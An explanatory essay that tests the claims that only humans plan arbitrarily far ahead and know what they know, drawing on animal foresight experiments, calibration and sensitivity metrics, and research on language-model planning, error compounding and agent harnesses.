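# Do only humans plan arbitrarily far ahead and know what they know? People and AI systems compared

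## The two claims and the terms needed to test them

Planning means choosing what to do by representing the future consequences of possible actions. Metacognition means assessing and regulating one's own thinking. Some writers hold that people do both in a way no current AI system can match. Their first claim is that only humans can plan arbitrarily far ahead, with no fixed limit. Their second is that only humans know what they know, so that a person can judge accurately which of her own answers to trust and an AI system cannot. Older claims of this sort compared people with other animals, as in Scientific American's *2 Mental Abilities Separate Humans from Animals*. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report in *Metacognition in LLMs* that researchers frequently consider metacognition missing from current AI systems.

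Each claim covers several abilities. A thirty-year-old who opens a pension is thinking about a date decades away, while a chess player who works out an eight-move combination is thinking about the next few minutes, but people would say both are thinking far ahead. The word "arbitrarily" is also ambiguous. It can describe competence, meaning what a system's rules would allow if memory and time were unlimited, or performance, meaning what the system actually does. People have limited memory and time, so they can't actually plan arbitrarily far ahead, and anyone who defends the claim for people must mean competence or something close to it.

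"Knowing what one knows" also covers several different abilities. A student can have a fair idea of her overall mark without knowing which questions she got wrong, or she can identify her weak answers and still overestimate her overall mark. In either case, she might not go back and check her answers. A teacher who has marked her work for years might predict her mark better than she can, which raises the question of whether the student has privileged access, meaning a way of knowing her own mind that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

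### Language models, agents and harnesses

The AI systems in this comparison are mostly language models. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions and solve tasks. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes it as "a machine for continuing text". A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained to write out its thinking before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this a chain of thought and notes that it takes extra computation each time someone uses the model.

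An agent is a language model that acts repeatedly through tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, and sees the results. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, memory and repeated turns. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, points out that testing an agent means testing the model and harness together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of research on long tasks, repeatedly found that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. A person organising a wedding also uses a calendar and a checklist, so a fair test of people against AI systems has to settle which aids each side may use.

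Chen and colleagues also distinguish three properties that people often confuse. The number of steps required is a property of the task, context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once) is a property of the model, and whether information survives from one session to the next is a property of the whole system. A model that can take in many books at once may still retain nothing the next day, and we can't tell from either fact whether it can plan.

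### Three senses of "far ahead"

Temporal reach is the length of time between making a plan and the situation it is for. Planning depth is the number of dependent steps an agent works out before acting. Execution length is how long an agent can work towards a goal before it fails, measured in steps or time.

Saving for a pension has a reach of thirty or forty years but very little depth, because the saver picks a fund, sets up a monthly payment and can then forget about it. A chess combination has a much shorter reach but far more depth. *Planning, Cognitive Reflection, Inter-Temporal Choice, and Risky Choice in Chess Players* (Campitelli, Labollita and Bilalić, 2025) describes how a player generates candidate moves, imagines one of them on the board, imagines the opponent's reply and her own answer to it, evaluates the final position, and only then chooses. Every step depends on the one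 before. The paper cites a study in which a grandmaster looked ahead as far as 40 plies (a ply is one move by one side), all of which would fit into an afternoon. Knitting a jumper from a printed pattern has an execution length of thousands of stitches but almost no depth, because the pattern supplies the plan.

Psychologists measure these things with different tests. Campitelli and colleagues compared 25 strong chess players, seven of them grandmasters, with 25 psychology students. In the Tower of London task, a puzzle about moving balls between pegs to reach a target arrangement, the chess players solved 98% of the problems and the students 72%. When choosing between a sum of money now and a larger sum later, the chess players took the later sum 49% of the time and the students 24%. Although the chess players solved nearly every puzzle, they still took the early money about half the time.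 The money test does not measure reach directly, since someone who prefers $3,400 this month may have pictured next month's $3,800 clearly.

Planning depth has no agreed unit. Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) note in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* that the concept lacks a unique definition. They measured depth by counting targets. Their participants traced a path through coloured "gems" on a grid, and a problem had depth five if solving it required considering five gems in advance. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) instead counts the plies, or single turns, that a language model looks ahead in a game. Reaching one gem may take several moves, so a depth of five in one study is not the same amount of planning as a depth of five in the other.

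For execution, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a simple formula. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never repairs a mistake. The chance of t faultless steps is then p multiplied by itself t times, and the length H at which that chance falls to a chosen level s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With s at 50%, an agent that gets 99% of steps right can handle a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it can handle about 693. Raising per-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points therefore makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

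Sinha and colleagues then tested execution without planning. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, told them which word to look up at every turn, and asked for the running total. The prompts therefore supplied both the plan and the knowledge the models needed. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models in this test, was nearly perfect on the first step, but when it had to answer without written reasoning, its chance of a faultless run fell below half within 15 turns. Its errors did not follow the formula, because mistakes already in the record made further mistakes more likely. Reasoning models largely avoided this effect, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. A system can therefore fail at a long task for reasons that have little to do with planning, and it can complete a very long task without planning.

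Counting steps is also an unreliable way to measure the length of a task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes. Only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything in the outside world. Repeated failures can also stretch a job of 20 operations to 80. The research organisation METR avoids these problems by measuring tasks in human working time. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.

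### Monitoring and control

Metacognition has two parts. Monitoring is judging how one's thinking is going, and control is acting on that judgment. A student who senses that she hasn't understood a chapter is monitoring, and if she then rereads it, that is control. The psychologists Nelson and Narens set out this scheme in 1990. In it, an "object level" does the task, and a "meta-level" above it receives information about the work and sends back adjustments.

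Monitoring and control can occur separately. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, gave 20 language models a set of 524 test items and, after most answers, asked the model whether to keep or withdraw the answer. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers 39 percentage points more often than right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept about 97% of its answers whether they were right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were correct. Cacioli reads the Gemini pattern as monitoring without control. It fits the absence of monitoring equally well, because keeping or withdrawing an answer is an act of control and doesn't show whether any judgment lay behind it.

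To measure the judgment itself, researchers usually ask people to rate their confidence. With a language model, they can either ask it to state its confidence as a percentage or read off the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) calls these measures explicit and implicit. The implicit measure generally separates right answers from wrong ones better, so any claim about "the model's confidence" has to specify which measure it refers to.

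### Calibration and sensitivity

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right at that confidence. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60% of the days she gives a 60% chance of rain. Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that researchers often conflate the two. A person's overall level of confidence may be high even if they can't pick out their errors, or low even if they can.

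The usual measure of calibration in computer science is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in bin k and N is the total number of answers. A score of zero is perfect. Overconfidence is a cruder measure, defined as average confidence minus the share of right answers when that difference is positive.

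The common measure of sensitivity is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Steyvers and Peters describe it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how the answers rank by confidence, so subtracting ten points from every rating would not change it.

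The Brier score mixes the two. It is the average of (f − c)², where f is the confidence as a fraction and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Fleming and Lau show how to split it:

Brier score = O + C − R

O is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, so it depends only on accuracy. C is the average squared calibration gap. R, the resolution, is how much accuracy differs between confidence levels.

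AUROC tends to rise when the questions get easier, even if self-assessment is no better. The ratio meta-d′/d′ corrects for this. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well someone tells two kinds of stimulus apart, in units of the noise in the evidence. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal judge of their own answers would produce the observed match between confidence and accuracy. A ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the evidence that went into the answers. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 0.7 as meaning that 30% of that evidence is missing from the confidence judgment. Liu and colleagues add that a ratio above 1 suggests that confidence uses information that did not drive the answer, as when someone notices a mistake just after replying.

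### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents each answer 100 questions and get 60 right. Agent A reports 60% confidence every time. Agent B, adapted from an example by Fleming and Lau, reports 90% confidence whenever it is right and 80% whenever it is wrong.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Average confidence | 60% | 86% |
| Overconfidence | 0 points | 26 points |
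| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.38 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.262 |

Agent A has a single bin, in which confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its calibration error is zero. Its ratings are all tied, so its AUROC is 0.5. Agent B has 60 answers at 90% confidence that are all right (a gap of 0.1) and 40 at 80% that are all wrong (a gap of 0.8), so its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. This figure depends on how the answers are binned, and a single bin from 80% to 100% would give an error of 0.26.

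Whether A or B knows what it knows depends on the measure. A is perfectly calibrated but has no idea which of its answers are wrong, while B has perfect sensitivity but is badly calibrated. Perfect calibration alone is not evidence of looking inward, because anyone who had seen A's past results could match its calibration by writing "60%" beside every answer without reading the questions.

B's ratings are much more informative, but only to a user who knows how to interpret them. A user who had checked a few dozen of B's answers could read 90% as "right" and 80% as "wrong" and would never be misled again. No relabelling of A's ratings would help. A user who didn't know how to interpret B's ratings, and acted on any answer rated 70% or more, would accept all 40 of B's errors.

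A has a slightly better Brier score than B. O is 0.24 for both. A's calibration and resolution terms are both zero, so its score is 0.24. B has the maximum possible resolution, which subtracts 0.24, but its calibration error adds 0.262, so its score is 0.262. This ranking is fragile, because B would have scored 0.202 and beaten A if it had given 70% instead of 80% for its wrong answers.

B is also unlikely to exist. If each question had two options and the answers came from the noisy evidence that signal detection theory assumes, an agent that got 60% right and used that evidence ideally would reach an AUROC of only about 0.58. The meta-d′/d′ ratio is 0 for A. It has no finite value for B, so B would need information about its errors that it did not use in answering. Real people and AI models fall between A and B, and a study that reports only one of these measures can make either people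 or models look good.

There are three views on the two claims. The first is that people and current AI systems differ in kind, because people have a capacity for open-ended planning or self-knowledge that the machines lack altogether. The second is that both have the same sorts of ability to different degrees, so the gap can narrow, close or reverse. The third is that human planning is shallower and human self-knowledge poorer than the two claims imply.

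## The case for a difference in kind

The view that people have a capacity machines lack altogether grew out of a claim about animals. In *Elements of Episodic Memory* (1983), the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished two kinds of conscious memory. Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as knowing that Wellington is the capital of New Zealand. Episodic memory is reliving a particular event, such as the lesson in which one learned it. Tulving held that only humans have episodic memory and compared using it to travelling in time. According to Osvath and Johansson's *A short natural history of mental time travels* (2024), he later explained that behaviourism had still been restraining memory research and he had wanted to stress that there was more to human memory.

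### Mental time travel

The psychologists Suddendorf and Corballis extended the claim from the past to the future in *Mental Time Travel and the Evolution of the Human Mind* (1997). They argued that people build imagined futures out of the same material as memories, and that this ability "constitutes a discontinuity between ourselves and other animals". In *The evolution of foresight* (2007), they pointed to patients with amnesia who could not answer simple questions about yesterday or say what might happen tomorrow. Children begin to answer both kinds of question accurately at around age four.

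The 2007 paper also comes closest to saying that people can plan arbitrarily far ahead. It says people can foresee and plan "virtually any specific future event", and it compares this ability to language because a person might imagine an unlimited number of futures.

That claim is about variety and has little bearing on how many steps ahead an animal can think. Suddendorf and Corballis themselves described a chimpanzee, Julia, who had to choose between two keys in a transparent box. Each key opened another box with another key in it, and the last box held either food or nothing. The sequence changed on every trial, so she could not memorize it, yet she could look up to five steps ahead before choosing the first key.

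Julia was after food the whole time, so she had not shown that she could plan for something she did not yet want. The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis states that animals other than humans cannot anticipate needs they do not currently have. Suddendorf and Corballis named it after Wolfgang Köhler, Norbert Bischof and Doris Bischof-Köhler. A lion that has just eaten leaves the zebras alone, but a person who has just eaten may still buy next week's food. When Suddendorf surveyed 73 primatologists, psychologists and ape-language researchers, only five sent observations that they thought might contradict the hypothesis, and none of these was a clear case.

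Suddendorf has kept to this view. In *The Invention of Tomorrow* (2022), he, Jonathan Redshaw and Adam Bulley argue that envisioning future events while recalling past ones was a key development in human evolution, according to Undark's review of the book, *The Power of Pondering the Future* (2022). But in *The recursive grammar of mental time travel* (2024), Redshaw describes a limit on how deeply people can nest one moment inside another, as when someone expects to look back and wish she had chosen differently.

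### Apes, jays, ravens and monkeys

Suddendorf and Corballis set a demanding standard for animals. The behaviour must solve a problem the animal does not face yet, and the experimenter must rule out luck, instinct and simpler kinds of learning.

In 2006, Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call taught bonobos and orangutans to use a tool to get grapes out of an apparatus. They then blocked the apparatus, laid out two suitable tools and six unsuitable ones, and sent each ape to a waiting room for an hour. On average, the apes took a suitable tool with them and brought it back in 7 of 16 trials, when random picking would have given about 4. One orangutan did so in 15 trials. That orangutan and the best bonobo also did better than chance when the wait lasted overnight.

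Suddendorf and Corballis replied that the same tools worked on every trial, so the apes could have learned that those tools were good to have. Mulcahy and Call had run a control for this, in which apes got a grape for returning with the right tool but never used it, and they did worse. But the control used four new apes, two of which never brought the tool back and so never learned that doing so earned a grape. The apes also presumably wanted grapes throughout, so the results don't count against the Bischof-Köhler hypothesis.

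Western scrub-jays, which hide food and come back for it, were a harder case for the sceptics. *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* (Yong, 2008) describes two experiments that Caroline Raby and colleagues at Cambridge published in 2007. In the first, eight jays spent three mornings in a room that always had breakfast and three in a room that never did. In the evenings they got powdered pine nuts, which they could eat but not store. Then one evening the researchers gave them whole nuts, and the birds hid three times as many in the room without breakfast as in the other. In the second experiment, one room served peanuts in the morning and the other dog kibble, and the jays stocked each room with the food it usually lacked. They had only one chance to store food in each experiment, so they could not have learned from the results of earlier hoarding.

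In *Bird Plans*, Milius collected reactions to a test of planning in jays. The psychologist Sara Shettleworth said the results were the first in any animal to meet the criteria for planning "unambiguously". Suddendorf called it the first test to make a strong case, but added that it did not show whether jays imagine the future as people do.

Shettleworth also suggested a simpler explanation, that jays tend to store a food wherever they have seen less of it. Amodio, Brea and colleagues (2021), in *Testing two competing hypotheses for Eurasian jays’ caching for the future*, tested this habit against planning. They rotated nine Eurasian jays through three compartments on a three-day cycle while the food alternated on a two-day cycle. A bird might find peanuts in compartment A on the first day, macadamia nuts on the fourth and peanuts again on the seventh. A jay that evened out past shortages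 would now store macadamia nuts there. A jay that had followed the pattern would expect macadamia nuts there the next morning and would store peanuts. The birds did neither and spread their food evenly. The experiment used a different species and a more complicated set-up, so it does not refute the 2007 result. But Nicola Clayton, who worked on both, did not find the planning effect in the experiment designed to isolate it.

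Kabadayi and Osvath, in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (2017), taught captive ravens to open a box with a stone and to trade a token for food. The researchers later offered the birds the stone or the token on a tray with three useless objects. The box or the trading partner appeared after a delay, in a different place. Five ravens took part, four in each task. Ravens do not normally use tools, and nobody has seen them barter in the wild, so instinct is a poor explanation for success at either task.

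| What the ravens had to do | Stone | Token |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the object, then use it 15 minutes later | 79% | 78% of chosen tokens traded |
| Choose the object, then use it 17 hours later | 89% | 96% |
| Choose the object over a small treat, with a 15-minute wait | 74% | 73% |
| Choose the object over a small treat, with the reward close at hand | 100% | 100% |

The ravens picked the useful object on every first trial, before they had experienced any delay in that task. According to Kabadayi and Osvath, this rules out habit. They also argued that the stone could not have had a fixed value of its own, because the ravens chose it over the treat more often when the reward was nearer.

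Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, replied that the experiment "does not demonstrate planning in ravens". Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, showed how a simpler process could produce much the same behaviour. In Lind's model, an animal sees something, responds to it, and then finds itself in a new situation. Two quantities change:

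Δv = α₁ (u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α₂ (u′ + w′ − w)

Here v is the learned value of that response to that sight, and w is the learned value of the sight itself. The new situation has an inborn value u′ (high for food, zero for a stone) and a learned value w′. The two α terms set the speed of learning. During training, the raven uses the stone at the box and gets food, so the sight of the box acquires value. Picking up the stone leads to the box, so the stone then acquires value from the box. When the stone later appears on the tray, the raven can take it because of that learned value, without picturing what will happen in 15 minutes or 17 hours.

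Lind simulated both the ape and the raven experiments and reproduced their main patterns. He concluded that one cannot rule out associative learning as a complete explanation. The first-trial successes do not rule it out, because the training came before the first trial. The ravens' higher score with a nearby reward is better evidence for planning, but Lind notes that Kabadayi and Osvath ran that test last. By then the ravens had more rewarded practice with the same objects, which could explain part of the increase.

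The claim about self-knowledge has a similar history. In 1997 Suddendorf and Corballis wrote that monkeys "do not seem to know what they know". In 2001 Robert Hampton, the later critic of the raven study, tested this in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*. Two monkeys saw a picture and, after a delay, had to pick it out from several. On most trials they could first choose whether to take the test, and on the rest they had to take it. A right answer earned a peanut, a wrong answer earned nothing, and declining always earned a less tasty pellet. Both monkeys were more accurate when they had chosen the test than when they were forced into it, and they declined more often when Hampton had shown them no picture. They chose before the test pictures appeared, so they could not have been reacting to how hard the options looked.

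Sceptics such as the philosopher Peter Carruthers answer that the monkey may respond to a faint memory much as it would to a faint sound, learning to associate faintness with the pellet without needing to form the thought "I have forgotten". The same doubt applies to Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw test of language models. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* (2012) makes a narrower claim of human uniqueness, suggesting that human metacognition may add one more level of control above those that animals have, and so allow more flexible planning.

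A sceptic can always propose a simpler mechanism, and few people have had to pass the same controls. *A spoon full of studies helps the comparison go down* (Scarf, Smith and Stuart, 2014) compared apes with preschool children on a test that Tulving proposed, based on an Estonian story. In the story, a girl dreams of a party where she cannot eat the pudding because she has no spoon, so she takes a spoon to bed the next night. Some great apes passed by the criteria used for the children. Corballis, one of the founders of the uniqueness claim, has also abandoned it. His *Language, Memory, and Mental Time Travel* (2019) traces mental time travel far back in evolution, partly because cells in a rat's hippocampus can represent routes the rat is not currently taking. He still thinks that human foresight probably exceeds that of any other animal, but that is a difference of degree.

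Suddendorf disagrees, writing in Scientific American's *A New Frontier in Animal Intelligence* that people "can simulate virtually any event and evaluate it in terms of likelihood and desirability", while the jays' skill is limited to hiding food. The evidence supports him on breadth, since no animal has shown anything like the range of plans in an ordinary diary. But it gives much weaker support to the idea that animals have no foresight at all, because the results of most of these experiments can be explained with or without foresight.

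### From animals to language models

The Bischof-Köhler hypothesis is hard to apply to AI. A language model asked for a packing list for Norway in January will include gloves, although it has never been cold. It has no current hunger or thirst to set aside, so the test that Suddendorf and Corballis designed for animals does not apply to it. People who see a difference in kind between humans and language models therefore base their argument on how the models work.

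Many arguments for a difference in kind started from GPT-4. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, published in March 2023 by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, praised the model but reported that it was weak at planning and had trouble distinguishing when it should be confident from when it was only guessing. The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport retells two of the planning failures. When asked to change one number on the left of 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 = 92 to make the total 106, GPT-4 gave a wrong answer (changing the 4 to a 6 works). When asked for a poem whose last line was its first line reversed, it opened with a line that made no sense backwards.

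In a 2024 New Yorker article, "Can an A.I. Make Plans?", Newport argued from such failures that language models of any size will never be able to simulate the future, because information passes through them in one direction and they cannot loop back to explore possibilities. Both tasks require such simulation, since a poet has to think about the last line while writing the first. A reader replied under Newport's summary of the article that information is limited to one direction only while a model produces a single token, which is a word or piece of a word. Each token joins the input for the next one, so the whole process contains a loop, and a model can write down a plan and then follow it.

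The reader was right about the mechanism. Bubeck and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 did better at arithmetic when it wrote out the intermediate steps. Reasoning models now do this as standard, and they reliably solve exercises like the one with 106. Bubeck later moved to OpenAI and in 2025 co-wrote a report on GPT-5's contributions to scientific research.

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues made a more careful case in a 2024 paper whose title begins *LLMs Can't Plan*. They argued that a language model cannot by itself produce plans that are guaranteed to work, or check whether a plan works, because it retrieves something close to plans it has seen. They proposed having the model suggest plans and a separate program test them. Later that year, Kambhampati's group reported that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, solved nearly all of their standard block-stacking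 problems, but far fewer when the researchers disguised the wording. In 2025, Kambhampati and colleagues warned against treating the text that such models write before answering as a record of thought.

Neither Newport nor Kambhampati claims that only humans can plan. Newport points out that other kinds of AI program already simulate the future and expects engineers to combine them with language models. Their objection is to a language model working alone, so it does not apply to an agent whose harness includes a planner or a checker.

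Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), defend a broader difference. They describe AI as "largely backward-looking and imitative" because it learns statistical patterns from existing data, and human thought as forward-looking because a person can hold a theory that the available data do not yet support and then produce the supporting data. Their main example is heavier-than-air flight, which some people believed in and worked towards while much of the evidence seemed to be against it. They also compare how much language each learns from. A recent language model trained on about 13 trillion tokens, more than 350,000 times the roughly 36.5 million words a child hears in its first five years.

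These figures show that people learn language from far less text, but not that a system trained on the past cannot represent the future. Suddendorf and Corballis hold that human foresight itself works by recombining remembered pieces, which suggests that such a system could represent the future too. Felin and Holweg's argument is stronger on experiment. A model that only answers questions can't gather new data, but an agent can run a program, look at the result and revise its guess. The fact that its training data comes from the past doesn't settle whether an agent would stick with an unpopular theory for years, as the pioneers of flight did.

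After GPT-5 was released in August 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, argued in *LLMs are not like you and me—and never will be* that these systems never form proper models of the world and "do not sanity check their own work". If he were right on both counts, language models could neither plan nor monitor themselves. His evidence was a series of blunders, including an illustrated list of Canadian prime ministers that GPT-5 produced, in which one died before he was born. Such errors are good evidence that GPT-5 was unreliable and did not check this list, but weaker evidence that language models can never check their work, because an agent can have that ability and fail to use it, as people often do.

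In 2026, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi made a similar claim about self-knowledge in the Scientific American article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*. He argued that a model cannot know when it is making things up because it cannot represent truth at all. He and his colleagues had asked 50 people and six language models to rate news sources and justify their ratings. The models' ratings were often similar to the people's, but their justifications drew on patterns of wording, while the people's referred to facts and past events.

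That experiment did not measure whether the models' confidence matched their accuracy, so it cannot show that they are unable to tell good answers from bad. If they were, their AUROC would be 0.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would not have withdrawn wrong answers so much more often than right ones in Cacioli's test. Quattrociocchi allows that a model can separate reliable claims from unreliable ones "by analogy to prior linguistic patterns", which makes his claim about how a model tells them apart rather than whether it can.

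Samuel Johnson and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell, also see metacognition as the missing part. In *Imagining and Building Wise Machines* (2024), they describe wisdom as a set of strategies for problems that analysis cannot solve. They argue that AI systems particularly struggle with the metacognitive strategies, such as recognising the limits of one's knowledge, which manage the others. But they wrote the paper to encourage engineers to build these strategies into machines, so they evidently think engineering can close the gap.

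### Whether errors must compound

In talks from 2023 onwards, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that systems which produce text one token at a time are doomed on long tasks. His argument uses the same formula as Sinha and colleagues' measure of execution length. If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ. With p at 99%, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of completing 1,000 is less than one in 20,000.

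The calculation is correct, but it assumes that nobody repairs a mistake. If an agent catches and repairs a fraction r of its errors as it goes, the chance of getting through n steps becomes

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

With p still at 99%, the results are as follows.

| Share of errors repaired | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

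The assumption that errors are independent matters too. Imagine that half of all tasks are easy for the model, with no errors, and half are hard, with a 2% chance of error at each step. The average error rate is still 1%, but the model now completes about 57% of its 100-step tasks without any repairs, because all the errors fall on the hard tasks. Errors can also cluster in a way that lowers performance, as when early mistakes led to later ones in Sinha and colleagues' test.

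LeCun is right that, unless repairs are perfect, the chance of success still falls towards zero as the task gets longer. But this applies to any agent that works in steps and sometimes makes mistakes, including a person. A builder laying 10,000 bricks will make mistakes, but when she sees that a course is out of line, she takes it down. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that people and language models differ in kind, unless only people can notice their mistakes.

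The first claim therefore depends partly on the second. An agent has to detect an error before it can repair it, so how far it can get through a plan depends on its monitoring and control as well as its accuracy. Making the plan also depends partly on knowing what one knows. *The Functions of Prospection* (2018) points out that people know their picture of the future could be wrong, so they take out insurance, keep receipts and pack an umbrella. An agent that could not doubt its own forecasts would see no reason to prepare for a different outcome.

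LeCun has not changed his mind about language models. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict the consequences of actions and choose actions accordingly. So he too expects machines to plan, but with world models rather than language models.

### Plans as commitments

A philosophical version of the claim concerns the nature of plans rather than the number of steps in them. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman argued that a plan is a kind of commitment. Someone who has decided to fly to Boston on Friday treats the matter as settled. She works out how to get to the airport, and she turns down a dinner on Friday evening without reconsidering the trip. She would reconsider if something important changed, but not whenever an appealing alternative came up. Bratman thought that people need such plans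 because they have little time to deliberate and have to coordinate with other people and with their own later selves.

Someone who sees a difference in kind can argue that a language model produces only descriptions of plans. On this view, it can predict what a planner would write, but it never commits itself to anything. A traveller planning a trip has paid for her ticket, her friends are expecting her, and she will end up at the wrong gate if she makes a mistake. A model that writes her itinerary has nothing at stake on the day she travels, and by then it may retain nothing of the conversation.

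Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, answer that Bratman's own account describes a plan by what it does: it settles some questions, raises others and rules out options that conflict with it. A plan stored in an agent's harness can do all of this if the agent returns to it in later sessions, works out the missing steps and refuses conflicting requests. In 1988 Bratman himself, with the computer scientists David Israel and Martha Pollack, published a design for an artificial agent whose existing plans filter the options it considers.

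This answers the objection about memory, since a harness can supply memory, but it only partly answers the one about stakes. A functionalist can say that stakes keep a person to her plan but are not part of what a plan is, and an opponent can reply that an agent which loses nothing by dropping a plan was never committed to it. The two sides might still agree on a test. If keeping to a plan requires stakes, an agent without them should abandon its plans more readily than a person does when something more attractive turns up. An experimenter could check this by offering both the equivalent of the ravens' small treat.

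## The case for a difference of degree, and the case that human ability is overstated

The functionalist answer to Bratman, that a plan is whatever does a plan's job, also applies to planning and self-assessment in general. If planning means choosing what to do by representing the consequences of possible actions, then anything that does this is planning, whatever it is made of. Most planners do this only partly. One traveller thinks of the train and forgets the ferry, while another remembers both and looks up the ferry's winter timetable. Metacognition varies too, since a student may catch one in ten of her mistakes or nine in ten. Experimenters can count forgotten steps and missed mistakes in machines as well as in people.

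Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, defends a version of this view in Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter of his book *What Is Intelligence?*. He suspects that the fast, automatic System 1 and the slow, deliberate System 2 that psychologists often describe are a single system, which can work in one step or in many. He points out that language models tend to take the same mental shortcuts as people when they answer at once, and avoid many of the resulting errors when they reason step by step. He thinks that *Portia* spiders, which have tiny brains but plan attacks on their prey, also do this in many small steps. On this view, a person, a spider and a language model differ mainly in how many steps they take and how much they can do in each.

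He also counts all step-by-step thinking as metacognition, because it involves thinking about one's own thoughts. That seems too broad, since a cook who follows a recipe she wrote last year is using her own thoughts without judging whether the recipe is good. By the same standard, a model's written reasoning is metacognition only where the model assesses a step or changes course because of that assessment.

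*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies the degree view by rating AI systems on a scale of what they can do, regardless of how they do it. The scale covers metacognitive tasks, such as knowing when to ask for help.

But defining an ability by what it does isn't enough to show that people and machines differ only in degree. Imagine that one child has memorised every sum of two numbers up to 99, and another has learned to add in columns and carry. They get the same marks on two-digit sums, but only the child who carries can add longer numbers and, given enough paper, numbers of any length. This is a difference in kind, even though it consists entirely in what the children can do. Someone who thinks that only humans can plan arbitrarily far ahead can say that people plan the way the second child adds. The degree view therefore needs evidence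 that no such difference in kind separates people from AI systems.

### Calendars, notebooks and harnesses

People do much of their long-range planning with things outside their heads. A couple with a 25-year mortgage don't keep 300 monthly payments in mind. The contract fixes the payments, the bank collects them, and a court can step in if the couple stop paying. It is hard to say how much of the plan they would carry out without the contract, the bank and the calendar. According to the parity argument, if these aids count towards the couple's ability to plan, then an AI agent's harness and memory files should count towards the agent's.

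It draws on a philosophical case for counting outside aids as part of the mind. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players therefore often press the button to find out whether the shape fits. If an implant in the player's brain did the turning, people would call it thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason not to call it thinking when it happens on a screen.

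Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a good memory, recalls the address and walks there too. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so they conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked.

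They list four features that make this case clear. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook, he can easily access it, he trusts its entries automatically, and he wrote each entry because he had consciously accepted it. They are unsure whether a belief needs the last feature.

Suppose an agent reads its notes at the start of every session and acts on them. A note it wrote last week, such as "the client wants the report by Friday", plays much the same role as Otto's entry. An instruction an engineer wrote into the harness lacks the fourth feature, because the agent did not put it there. So the case for counting an agent's own notes is stronger than the case for counting the whole harness.

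Critics such as the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that using a tool doesn't make it part of one's mind. But the parity argument doesn't depend on tools being part of the mind. Even someone who thinks the mind is confined to the brain has to compare people and AI systems on the same terms, either allowing both the couple's contract and the agent's files or excluding both.

A more serious objection is that people designed the harness. Chen and colleagues define a harness to include the code for retrying failed steps and recovering from them. An engineer who writes such code has foreseen that steps will fail, so some of the agent's apparent foresight, monitoring and control may really be the engineer's.

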